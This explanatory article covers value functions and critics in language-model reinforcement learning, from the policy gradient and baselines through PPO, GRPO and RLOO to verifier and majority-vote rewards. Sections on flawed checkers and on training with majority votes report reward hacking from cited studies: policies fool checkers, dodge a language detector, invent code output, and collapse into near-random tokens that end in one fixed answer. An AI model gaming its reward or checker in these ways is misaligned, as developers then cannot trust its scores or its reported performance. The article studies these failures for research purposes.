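# Learning value functions for language model reinforcement learning without reward models

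## What a value function does in language model training

A value function predicts how much reward will follow from each situation in a chain of decisions. It comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. For a language model, the situation is an unfinished answer, and the value function predicts how well that answer will turn out if the model keeps writing as it usually does.

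Developers apply reinforcement learning to a language model after it has learned to imitate large amounts of text. The model writes answers to many prompts, a program or another model scores them, and the training algorithm changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Each answer usually gets a single score at the end, which gives little information about which parts earned it. A value function can supply some of this information by estimating the expected score as the answer is written. If the estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while the model writes one line of a proof, that line probably helped. The value function is often a second neural network, called the critic, and its training targets can come entirely from the language model's own sampled answers, with no human ratings.

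### Text generation as a sequence of decisions

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each point it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure draws one of them. Wen, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Critic More*, set this out as a Markov decision process, the standard formal model of step-by-step choice:

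- The state s_t is the prefix: the prompt x plus all the tokens written so far.
- The action a_t is the next token.
- The next state is s_t · a_t, where the dot means joining the token to the end of the prefix.
- The reward is zero at every token except the last, where a checker scores the whole answer between 0 and 1.

The policy, written π(a | s), is the language model, which assigns a probability to each possible next token. A completion, or rollout in many papers, is one full answer sampled from the policy for a prompt.

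One feature of this set-up makes language models easier to reason about than most reinforcement learning problems. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses a thermostat as an introductory example: the controller switches the heater on or off, and physics outside its control determines how fast the room warms. Text has no such physics. Once the policy has picked a token, the next prefix is fixed, so all the uncertainty about how an answer will end comes from the policy's own later choices. (This stops being true when the model uses tools or browses the web, because the replies it gets back can vary.)

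The problem is hard because a response can be thousands of tokens long, and each token is a decision, but the whole response receives a single reward. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how training methods divide credit among actions, reports that an answer to a school-level maths problem runs to about 500 tokens, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 on problems from the AIME, an American competition.

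### Return, value and advantage

The return from token t is the total reward that a completion collects from that token onward:

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes distant rewards count for less. Work on language models nearly always sets it to 1. Lambert explains that the reward is for the completion as a whole, so discounting would shrink the credit of early tokens without a principled justification. With γ = 1 and one reward R at the end, the return at every token of the completion is R.

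The value of a prefix is the expected return from it if the policy continues from there:

V(s) = E[ G_t | s_t = s ]

When the checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the value of a partial response is the probability that the policy will go on to answer correctly. This probability depends on the policy, so a half-finished proof may have a higher value for a strong model than for a weak one, and its value changes during training.

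The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return after choosing token a at prefix s and then following the policy. Because adding a token leads to exactly one new prefix, and no reward arrives along the way, the action value equals the value of the longer prefix. Wen and colleagues extend this to the last token by letting the value of a finished answer be its score. The advantage, which measures how much better a token is than the policy's average choice at that prefix, then takes a very simple form:

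A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) = V(s · a) − V(s)

The advantage of a token is the change in value it causes. The main reason to want an accurate value function is that the values of all prefixes determine the advantage of every token. At any given prefix, advantages average to zero over the policy's choices, because V(s) is the average of V(s · a).

A small example makes the quantities concrete. From a prompt x, the model takes step A or step B, each with probability 1/2. After A it reaches a correct answer with probability 0.8, after B with probability 0.2. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Then:

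- V(x) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5
- V(x · A) = 0.8, so the advantage of A is 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3
- V(x · B) = 0.2, so the advantage of B is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3

Without access to these numbers, the training algorithm has to use completions, each scored 0 or 1, to infer that A is the better step.

### The policy gradient and the baseline

Let J(θ) be the average return of the policy with parameters θ. Training should move θ in the direction that raises J. The obstacle is that J averages over completions whose probabilities themselves depend on θ. The way round it is an identity from calculus, ∇p = p ∇log p, which turns the gradient of an average into an average that one can estimate by sampling. The log-probability of a completion is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, which gives the policy gradient:

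∇J(θ) = E[ Σ_t G_t ∇log π(a_t | s_t) ]

The term ∇log π(a_t | s_t) is the direction in parameter space that makes the chosen token more likely, and the return sets how far to move. With scores of 0 and 1, this rule makes every token of a successful completion more likely and does nothing after a failure. The resulting gradient estimate is correct on average but very noisy.

The usual remedy is a baseline, a number b(s) subtracted from the return. The algorithm then multiplies each direction by G_t − b(s_t), so that results better than expected make tokens more likely and results worse than expected make them less likely. The subtraction leaves the average update unchanged provided the baseline does not depend on the chosen token. For any prefix s:

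E[ b(s) ∇log π(a | s) ] = b(s) Σ_a π(a | s) ∇log π(a | s) = b(s) Σ_a ∇π(a | s)

= b(s) ∇ Σ_a π(a | s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all possible tokens sum to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The argument would fail if the baseline depended on the token, because the baseline could not then be factored out of the sum. *LE CRITIQUE* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) states a somewhat wider condition, under which the baseline may also use information from outside the prefix, as long as that information is independent of the chosen token given the prefix. It also points out that a poorly trained critic, used only as a baseline, adds noise but does not bias the average update.

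In the example, subtracting a baseline cuts the variance of the gradient estimate by more than half. Suppose one parameter θ controls the first step, with π(A) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and training starts at θ = 0, where both steps are equally likely. Then ∇log π is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, and the true gradient is 0.15. Without a baseline, one completion gives an estimate of +0.5 with probability 0.4 (A, then success), −0.5 with probability 0.1 (B, then success) and 0 otherwise. These estimates average 0.15, matching the true gradient, and their variance is 0.1025. Subtracting V(x) = 0.5 changes the possible estimates to +0.25, with probability 0.8, and −0.25, with probability 0.2. The average is still 0.15, but the variance drops to 0.04.

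One completion in five still pushes the first step the wrong way, because a good step can lead to a failure and a bad step can lead to a success. Using the true advantages of +0.3 and −0.3 in place of G − V(x) would remove this noise, so every completion would give exactly 0.15. But computing the true advantages requires the true values of x · A and x · B, which a learned critic only approximates. Once the critic's predictions replace the observed return, its errors no longer cancel out.

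### How a value function differs from a reward model

A critic and a reward model are both usually language models with an extra output that produces a number, and newcomers often confuse them. A reward model scores a finished answer. Developers typically train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, labeled to show which one people preferred, and then use its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, which defines what the policy should aim for. A critic, or value function, predicts the reward from an incomplete answer. The reward can come from any source, so a team can train a critic without a reward model, for instance when a program checks the final answer against a known solution.

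A value function is more similar to what Lambert calls an outcome reward model, a network that estimates at every token whether the completion will end in a correct answer. With a reward of 1 or 0 and no discounting, that is nearly the definition of value. The difference is that an outcome reward model learns from a fixed set of labelled answers, while a value function learns from completions of the current policy, so its targets change as the policy changes.

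*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes process reward models, which evaluate whether the current step of reasoning is correct, from value models, which estimate the potential to reach the right answer later. In the running example, step B might be valid but lead into a calculation that the model usually gets wrong. A process reward model should then rate the step as correct, although its value is only 0.2. A wrong step can also have a high value if the model is likely to notice the mistake and recover.

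Zhang and colleagues encountered this difference while building process reward models for the Qwen team at Alibaba. They labelled each step by having a model finish the solution from there eight times and recording whether it reached the right answer, which in effect measures value. A model trained on 860,000 examples with these labels scored an average of 40.1 on ProcessBench, which tests finding the first wrong step in a solution. A model trained on about 264,000 examples with human labels scored 56.5. The order reversed when the models picked the best of eight finished answers, with 65.9% accuracy for the value-like labels and 64.9% for the human ones. That one-point gap is too small to support a conclusion, but the ProcessBench result is hard to explain unless the chance of success from a step and the correctness of the solution so far are different quantities.

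### PPO and its critic

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) brought critics into language model training. John Schulman and colleagues published it in 2017 as a general reinforcement learning algorithm, and it became the standard method for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which was used to train InstructGPT and ChatGPT. In that setting, the critic is typically a copy of the language model with an added layer that outputs one number per token.

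One round of training goes like this. The policy writes a batch of completions, and the reward model or checker scores them. The critic reads each completion and predicts the return at every token. Subtracting the prediction from the return gives an estimated advantage for each token. The algorithm then updates both networks. It moves the critic's predictions V_φ(s_t), where φ stands for the critic's parameters, towards their value targets. In the simplest version the targets are the observed returns, and the critic's loss is

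Σ_t ( V_φ(s_t) − G_t )²

PPO moves the policy along the policy gradient. It often takes several gradient steps on the same batch, so as a safeguard it tracks how far each token's probability has shifted since the policy generated the batch. Once the shift in the desired direction passes a set limit, that token stops contributing to the update. Most implementations also have a setting between 0 and 1, called lambda, that controls how much the advantage estimate relies on observed returns (at 1) or on the critic's later predictions (at 0).

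A critic improves on a single baseline per prompt after the first step. In the example, if the critic is accurate and lambda is 1, a completion that chooses A and then fails gives step A an advantage of 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and the next token an advantage of 0 − 0.8 = −0.8. It is reasonable to penalize the later token more, since the completion was likely to succeed after choosing A. If the completion succeeds instead, A gets +0.5 and the next token gets only +0.2, because success was already likely.

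### Group baselines: GRPO and RLOO

Another way to estimate the expected return, without a critic, is to have the policy answer the same prompt several times and average the returns of those completions. This average, called the group baseline, is the estimate for every token in them. Two algorithms made this approach popular in 2024.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The researchers sampled 64 completions per question, subtracted the group's mean score from each completion's score, divided by the group's standard deviation, and assigned the result to every token in that completion. They kept PPO's limit on how far the policy may move in one round. They dropped the critic but kept a reward model, which shows that the critic can be removed without removing the reward model.

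REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, or RLOO, is a method that Wouter Kool and colleagues proposed in 2019 and that Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, brought to the training of language models on human preferences. For completion i in a group of K, the baseline is the average return of the other K − 1:

b_i = (1/(K − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} R_j

Leaving out the completion's own return makes the baseline independent of the tokens being evaluated, so subtracting the baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged. The GRPO mean includes that return and so is not independent of those tokens, but Venkatraman and colleagues show that the effect is slight. Without the division by the standard deviation, the GRPO advantage equals the RLOO advantage times (K − 1)/K.

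Here is one possible group of four completions from the running example, with the standard deviation left out:

| First step | Return | GRPO advantage | RLOO advantage | True advantage of the first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +0.25 | +0.33 | +0.3 |
| A | 1 | +0.25 | +0.33 | +0.3 |
| A | 0 | −0.75 | −1.00 | +0.3 |
| B | 1 | +0.25 | +0.33 | −0.3 |

Each value in the GRPO column is three quarters of the corresponding RLOO value. In the last two rows, both methods push the first step in the wrong direction. This unlucky draw would occur in about one group out of fifty, and the errors average out over many groups, but it shows how coarse the signal is. Dividing by the standard deviation, here 0.43, would stretch the GRPO values to about +0.58 and −1.73. Lambert reports that this division is known to give extra weight to questions the model nearly always or almost never solves, so a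 variant called Dr. GRPO omits it.

Group methods also estimate values. Wen and colleagues observe that the group mean is an estimate of V(x), the value of the prompt, and Ahmadian and colleagues describe their baseline as akin to a "parameter-free value-function". However, these methods don't estimate values for prefixes that extend past the prompt.

### Why many teams dropped the critic

The most obvious reason to drop the critic was the memory and compute it requires. Ahmadian and colleagues note that PPO on human preferences can require four models in memory at once: the policy, a frozen reference copy that keeps the policy from drifting too far, the reward model and the critic. The critic is typically as large as the policy and also has to be trained. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, so a second network of that size would add greatly to the memory and compute needed for training.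 Its developers chose GRPO, which has no critic, as they explain in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

A value is the average final reward over everything the policy might write next. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) argued that predicting this reward from a partial answer is inherently difficult when only the outcome is rewarded, and that long reasoning makes it harder because the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote early on. The difficulty is real but less damaging than it sounds, because the average already includes those revisions. If early text gives little information about the outcome, the true value stays close to the value of the prompt, and an accurate critic would predict that.

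The experiments behind the shift are evidence against letting the critics of the time replace observed returns, but they give little reason to stop using a critic as a baseline. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the DeepSeek researchers found that PPO with lambda at 0.95, the default in most open-source implementations, did considerably worse than GRPO. PPO came close to GRPO with lambda at 1, where the critic still supplies the baseline but no longer replaces any of the observed return. Ahmadian and colleagues saw the same pattern when training on human preferences, with reward falling steadily as lambda fell across the settings they tried (1, 0.95, 0.5 and 0).

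Ahmadian and colleagues argued that the whole completion should be treated as a single action, without modeling partial answers, because only full answers earn a reward. Their simpler policy gradient methods beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate across the models and datasets they tested. They suggested that a pretrained model concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each point, so the noise that critics are meant to reduce is small to begin with. This seems plausible for chat answers and summaries. It is much less clear whether it holds for reasoning tens of thousands of tokens long, which the tests did not cover.

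Some researchers have since returned to using critics, because group methods have their own drawbacks. Group methods give every token in a completion the same credit, so one mistake at the end of a good proof counts against the entire proof. Venkatraman and colleagues stress that training also has to wait for the slowest completion in each group, a problem that gets worse as answers get longer. In the experiments in *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), methods with a value function were more sample-efficient than methods without one. Wen and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on olympiad proofs and used a critic's scores for unfinished answers in place of the final reward, but only on problems where the critic had already proved accurate. GRPO's best score on a benchmark of olympiad-level proofs was 18.5%, and their method exceeded it while using 2.5 times less computation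 to generate text.

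## Where the return comes from when there is no reward model

A critic learns to predict a return, so something has to score the finished completions first. Descriptions of training without a reward model often run together three different claims about that score:

- **No learned reward model.** A fixed program computes the score, not a network trained on preferences.
- **No human labels.** Nobody has rated the completions, and nobody has supplied the right answers either.
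- **No outside judgement of quality.** The score depends only on what the policy produces, with no answer key, test or proof checker to compare it against.

With a maths dataset that has an answer key, nobody rates the model's completions, but people wrote or collected the answers. A proof checker working on theorem statements generated by software needs neither human ratings nor human-supplied answers, but it is still an outside judge. Majority voting among the model's own completions uses no human ratings, human-supplied answers or outside judge. A critic can learn from any of these scores, but its predictions mean something different in each case.

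### The sources of return compared

| Source of the return | Outside judgement? | Human work that remains | Value of a prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer compared with a reference | Yes | Questions, reference answers, rules for which answers count as equal | Probability that the rules will match the final answer to the reference |
| Unit tests on a program | Yes | Task descriptions and usually the tests | Probability that the finished program will pass these tests |
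| Proof checker | Yes | Formal theorem statements, or a method for producing them | Probability that the checker will accept the finished proof |
| Majority vote | No | Questions, rules for extracting the final answer | Probability that the final answer will match the most common one |
| Measurable property, such as length | No | The choice of property | Expected amount still to come, such as the number of tokens left |

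Researchers call training on the first three sources reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) surveys the versions that use no human labels and divides them into two groups. Intrinsic rewards come from the model itself, either from agreement among its completions or from its confidence, for instance how much probability it gave to the tokens it wrote. External rewards come from a procedure or from data outside the model. For example, finding the integral of a function is hard, but a program can quickly check a proposed integral by evaluating it at a few points. Ordinary text can also supply a reward, which the model earns by predicting the next words correctly, so the human work is writing the text.

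He and colleagues argue that external rewards are the better long-term source, because a compiler or a proof checker does not become less reliable as the model improves. This argument is convincing for the checking step itself, but people can still give the checker the wrong thing to check. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, cites a measurement that 28.5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, accept incorrect patches. Xin also cites an audit of five benchmarks for Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, that produced 4,833 findings. Lean can guarantee that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches the theorem somebody had in mind.

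### Checkers that reject correct answers

A rule-based checker that compares an answer with a reference can reject a correct answer because it is written differently, such as "0.5π" instead of "90°". Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured how often such checkers make mistakes. They collected 8,000 model responses to questions from four maths training sets and used GPT-4o to label whether each response matched the reference. Human judgements on 1,000 of them agreed closely with the labels. Three popular checkers then judged the responses of a strong reasoning model. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but they accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average, and 78% on one of the harder datasets. The share fell further as the models producing the answers got stronger, so this kind of external reward becomes less reliable as models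 improve.

Xin tested four checkers without any model responses, by rewriting 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop. Across 307,420 verdicts, the checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the equivalent answers. For the default configuration of one popular library, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. *TinyV* (2025) instead identifies natural language in the answer or the reference as the main cause. The two results are compatible because Xin's rewrites show what checkers cannot handle, but not how often models write that way.

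If the errors strike at random, they do little harm to the direction of training. Let α be the share of correct answers that the checker accepts and β the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The probability of acceptance from a prefix with true value V(s) is then

V_check(s) = αV(s) + β(1 − V(s)) = β + (α − β)V(s)

An advantage is a difference between two values, so the constant β cancels and every advantage is multiplied by α − β. With α = 0.86 and β = 0, the advantages of steps A and B in the running example shrink from ±0.3 to ±0.258. Their signs stay the same, and the only effect is slower training.

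Errors that depend on the form of the answer are more dangerous. Suppose step A leads to answers written as fractions, and the checker rejects 80% of the correct ones. The value after A falls from 0.8 to 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, while the value after B stays at 0.2. Step A then gets an advantage of −0.02 and step B gets +0.02. Even a critic that predicts these returns exactly will steer the policy towards the worse step.

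The policy may recover by learning to write decimals after step A. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) saw this kind of recovery in controlled experiments in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two small models to add and subtract decimal numbers, which is easy to check exactly, and deliberately added errors to the checker. With an exact checker, the models improved from about 20% correct to about 90%. When the checker rejected correct answers containing a common formatting symbol, the models learned to avoid the symbol and reached a similar final accuracy later. Even a checker that rejected every correct answer in English only caused a longer delay. One model switched to Chinese, and the other inserted repeated words that made the language detector misclassify its answers.

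### Checkers that accept wrong answers

Accepting wrong answers did more damage in the same experiments. One checker accepted any answer close enough to the right one. By about step 50, almost every completion earned a reward, and accuracy stopped improving well short of its usual level. Another checker accepted every answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models put it at the start of mostly sound calculations, and accuracy again levelled off too early. When the word was "python", they learned to write Python-like code and invent its output, and accuracy fell to nearly zero.

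The checker's initial error rate did not predict how badly training would go. Egashira and colleagues halved the interval of accepted answers so that it lay entirely above or entirely below the correct answer. This checker made fewer mistakes at the start than the symmetric one, but the models ended up worse, probably because it taught them to consistently overestimate or underestimate. Using an exact checker at every tenth step repaired most of the damage where accuracy had levelled off, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it at every second step.

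These runs had no critic, but a critic would have learned to predict a value close to 1 at every prefix once nearly every completion earned 1. Its predictions would then have been almost perfect, and the advantages almost zero. Its error against the returns would not have revealed the problem, because the returns were wrong.

Real checkers have gaps of this kind too. One of the four in Xin's audit allows a relative error of one part in 10,000, so it rejected every answer that was off by one when the correct number was below 10,000 and accepted every such answer when the correct number was 10,000 or more. This tolerance is harmless for most school problems but a serious problem for questions in number theory.

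A language model can serve as a more flexible checker, but it brings a learned judge back into training. Huang and colleagues used a small model to recheck answers that the rules had rejected. Average accuracy on six maths benchmarks rose from 55.0% with rules alone to 57.3%, comparing the best checkpoint of each run. They then fine-tuned the checker to judge a fixed set of answers more accurately, but the policy learned to fool it and peaked at 55.6%. Meaningless additions such as empty characters or garbled text could fool the checkers that write out their reasoning before deciding. A checker's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor predictor of its accuracy against a policy that training rewards for finding its mistakes.

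### Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

A checker that reads only the final answer can grade every answer correctly and still reward bad reasoning. Suppose a model makes an early mistake on a multiple-choice question with four options and ends up guessing. The value of its prefix is 0.25, because one guess in four earns the reward. If an invalid shortcut gives the right answer to 90% of the training questions, the value after taking the shortcut is 0.9. Both values are accurate, and the high value of the shortcut will make the policy take it more often.

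Whether this is a failure depends on what the developers want. The shortcut is useful if only the answer matters and later questions resemble the training questions. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) argue that the path matters as much as the answer in complex reasoning, so rewards should discourage shortcuts and encourage faithful intermediate steps. A proof checker does this automatically because it rejects any proof with an invalid step. A reward based on a reference answer contains no information about whether the steps were valid, and a better critic cannot make up for that.

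### Majority votes as a return

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) computes the return without reference answers. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had the policy answer each question 64 times and treated the most common final answer as correct. Completions with that answer earned 1 and the rest 0. The training questions came from the benchmarks themselves, without their answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. In a smaller experiment on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, PPO improved at about the same rate as GRPO, so a critic can learn from this kind of return.

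The method works even on questions where the majority is usually wrong. At the start of training on the AIME, only 37% of the majority answers were correct, but 92% of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to a "lucky hit", in which the wrong answers are scattered, so most of them differ from the majority answer and correctly earn 0 even if the majority answer is also wrong.

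Rewards can reach that 92% accuracy even when every positive reward goes to a wrong answer. For example, four of 64 completions might give the same wrong answer, one the right answer, and the other 59 various other wrong answers. The four earn 1 and the right one earns 0, so only the other 59 rewards are correct, which is 92% of the total. The policy would then learn to repeat the wrong answer that earned 1.

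More voters would help only if the policy already favours the right answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate the error due to sampling from the error due to the policy's own preference. Take a question with two possible answers, and let ρ be the probability that the policy gives the right one. With m votes, the probability that the sampled majority differs from the answer the policy really favours is at most

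exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

For ρ = 0.6, this limit is about 0.27 with 65 votes and 0.006 with 257. For ρ = 0.4 the limits are the same, but the favoured answer is now the wrong one, so extra votes make the mistake more likely. We cannot tell from the votes alone which case we are in.

In the running example, a wrong majority reverses the sign of each advantage. Suppose all failed completions give the same wrong answer, and that answer wins the vote. A completion then earns a reward of 1 for giving the wrong answer, so the value is 0.2 after step A and 0.8 after step B, and the advantages are −0.3 for A and +0.3 for B. As training makes A less likely, the wrong answer gains votes. Once the probability of choosing A has fallen from 0.5 to 0.4, the policy answers correctly 44% of the time, and the right answer would win a vote among 65 completions only about one time in six. *Tool Verification for Test-Time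 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same feedback loop and reports that wrong majorities become much more common on harder benchmarks.

### What happens when training on votes continues

Majority voting produces real early gains, but they tend not to last on large training sets. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority votes over DAPO, a set of about 17,000 maths problems. Accuracy on other benchmarks at first rose as fast as in training with correct answers, peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, and then collapsed just as the self-assigned reward jumped towards its maximum. The model had learned to write nearly random tokens followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. Identical answers always agree, so this behaviour maximises the return the model was given, and an ideal critic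 would predict 1 everywhere.

Collapse can be harder to spot. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that after a model trained with majority voting collapsed, its reasoning stayed largely structured, and only the final answer became a fixed wrong one. The model's scores on programming tasks, which do not use that answer format, hardly changed.

He et al. tried to prevent the collapse by tuning the training settings for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, also trained on DAPO. Nearly all settings eventually failed, and the most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps. They explain this pattern by proving that if the majority answer never changes and each update makes it more likely, the policy's probability of giving it converges to 1, whether or not it is right.

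In runs of 600 steps, training collapsed on sets of 512 or more problems but not on sets of 32 or 128. He and colleagues suggest that a small set changes the model's behaviour only locally. When they trained on 32 problems selected so that nearly every initial majority answer was wrong, accuracy on two other benchmarks still improved. They attribute this to training making the model more confident in general, which helps on any question where its most likely answer was already right. A rise in benchmark accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the returns were correct.

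Training can also collapse on small test sets. Wang and colleagues ran TTRL with five models on six benchmarks. Three of the 30 runs collapsed, two of them on the 2025 AIME with models that had started below 1% accuracy. A method that rewards confidence instead of agreement collapsed in 11 of 30 runs. In one run that did not count as a collapse, TTRL still lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's accuracy from 39.5% to 10.9% on the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test.

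Averages can also hide losses on individual questions. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked each question through TTRL training for three models. Across two benchmarks, 44.5% of the questions were solvable from the start and stayed solvable, 21.6% got worse and only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. The losses were largest for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, where 53.8% of questions got worse even though average accuracy rose. For the stronger Qwen3-4B, just 0.8% got worse.

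Lin and colleagues conclude that TTRL mostly makes models more consistent on questions they could already answer. This does not fully fit a result from Zuo and colleagues, whose Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B ended more than 20 points above the accuracy of its own initial majority vote on AMC, another competition benchmark. Training that only reinforced the initial majority on each question could not have passed that level, so improvement must have carried over between questions, at least for that model. The distinction matters for a critic because, when a question's majority has flipped from right to wrong, the critic's targets are consistent and easy to predict but favor wrong answers over right ones.

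Returns can also be correct and still give the model nothing to learn from. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to find paths through graphs with ten branches of ten nodes each. When trained only on these graphs, the model never found a correct path, so every return was 0. A critic that predicted 0 at every prefix would have been exactly right, and every advantage would have been 0. Two of the methods they tested estimate how much each reasoning step helps, but neither got the model to start learning. When they mixed in smaller graphs that the model could sometimes solve, it began to earn rewards on those and eventually solved the large graphs too, with the same algorithm and checker.

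## Turning one completion into a target for every token

Once a completion has a score, the usual way to train a critic is very simple: every token of the completion gets that score as its value target. If the model writes 2,000 tokens and the answer is correct, the critic sees 2,000 prefixes, from the bare prompt to the almost finished answer, and the target for each of them is 1. If the answer is wrong, all 2,000 targets are 0. With one reward at the end and no discount, the return is the same at every token. (The targets start to differ between tokens if rewards arrive along the way, if there is a discount, or if the critic's own later predictions enter the target.)

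A proof may go well for a page and then fail because of one line. Its prefixes then have very different values, but they all get a target of 0, which looks wrong at first.

### Why identical targets lead to different values

Averaged over completions, the critic's squared-error loss is

E[ Σ_t ( V_φ(s_t) − R )² ]

Pick one prefix s and let v be the critic's prediction there. Only the completions that pass through s affect what v should be, and each of them contributes exactly one term. To find the average of these terms, write v − R as (v − V(s)) + (V(s) − R) and expand the square. The cross term averages to zero, because R averages to V(s) over the completions that continue from s. What remains is

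E[ (v − R)² | s ] = (v − V(s))² + Var(R | s)

The last term measures the randomness of the outcome and doesn't depend on v, so the loss is smallest when v = V(s). The same argument applies to each prefix, so a critic that can make an independent prediction for every prefix minimises the total loss by predicting the true value of each one.

Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, gave a version of this proof for language models. In a finite sample, they showed, the best prediction for a partial solution is the share of the sampled solutions passing through it that ended correctly. For 100 typical completions of the running example, the shares are:

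| Prefix | Completions passing through it | Targets equal to 1 | Average target |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 100 | 50 | 0.5 |
| x · A | 50 | 40 | 0.8 |
| x · B | 50 | 10 | 0.2 |

Ten of the completions that choose A fail, and each gives the critic a target of 0 at a prefix whose value is 0.8. Only the average over completions shows that A is the better step.

Even a perfect critic has a loss well above zero here. When outcomes are 0 or 1, its expected loss at state s is V(s)(1 − V(s)), which is 0.25 at the prompt and 0.16 after either step. A training loss close to zero is therefore a warning sign unless the outcomes are almost fully predictable.

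The proof assumes that the text after each prefix is a fair sample of what the policy would write next. Sampled completions meet this condition at every token because, as Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, the rest of a completion after any token is itself a completion of the text so far. They found that training on all of these positions was important for their value model's performance. The proof also assumes unlimited data, which is much less realistic. A prefix of several hundred tokens will usually occur only once, so its average target is a single 0 or 1. The critic can estimate the prefix's value accurately only by learning from similar prefixes in other completions.

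Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, object to the shared target because, they argue, a value is an average over possible continuations and the target comes from just one. Each target does come from one continuation, but the prediction that minimises the loss is an average over them. Their alternative requires only that the critic's predictions, averaged over a completion, match its reward, which barely constrains the individual predictions. In the running example, suppose the critic makes one prediction after the first step and another after the finished answer. A prediction of 0.8 after A fits perfectly if the critic then predicts 1.2 for a correct answer and −0.8 for a wrong one. A prediction of 0.3 after A fits equally well if the critic then predicts 1.7 for a correct answer and −0.3 for a wrong one. The true values, 0.8 after A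 and then 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, do not minimise this loss.

Their experiments still provide some evidence. They used the critics to steer small models during generation, and with Qwen3-1.7B the alternative loss raised the harmlessness score from 12.99 to 16.25 and the helpfulness score from 3.13 to 5.53. They also report that critics trained on shared targets tended to predict nearly the same value at every token. They trained the critics on existing datasets of responses scored by a reward model, so it is unclear how far these results apply to critics that learn from a policy's own completions. But shared targets do make it hard for a critic to learn much more than how to judge the prompt, and a critic that has learned little else should give nearly flat predictions.

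### Thousands of targets, one outcome

A completion of 2,000 tokens gives 2,000 targets but only one random outcome. If it succeeds by luck, all 2,000 targets are too high.

The error in a target is R − V(s), the difference between the outcome and the true value. In the running example, this error has a variance of 0.25 at the prompt and 0.16 after the first step, and the correlation between the two errors is √(0.16/0.25) = 0.8. For any two prefixes of a completion, the correlation is the square root of the ratio of the later variance to the earlier one, so it is close to 1 across any stretch of text in which the value hardly changes.

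Suppose somebody wanted to estimate a single number from n observations, with a correlation of ρ between the errors of any two. They would be worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent observations. For n = 2,000 and ρ = 0.8 this comes to 1.25. A critic has to estimate many different values, so the formula is only a rough guide, but counting tokens clearly overstates the amount of data by a huge factor. Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, see this as a main reason why ordinary critics are noisy: prefixes that differ a lot in how far the reasoning has got receive nearly identical supervision.

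DeepMind had the same problem when it built AlphaGo, the program that beat the European champion at Go. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes a value network that was trained to predict the winner from a board position, first using complete games from an online Go server. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share one target, so the network memorised the games' results instead of learning to judge positions. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training set but 0.37 on the test set.

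Their remedy was to let AlphaGo's policy network play against itself and to take only one position from each game. After training on 30 million such positions, the value network had an error of 0.226 on the training set and 0.234 on the test set. The new games differed in kind from the old ones, so the lower test error may not be entirely due to the sampling. The better evidence is that the gap between training and test error shrank from 0.18 to less than 0.01.

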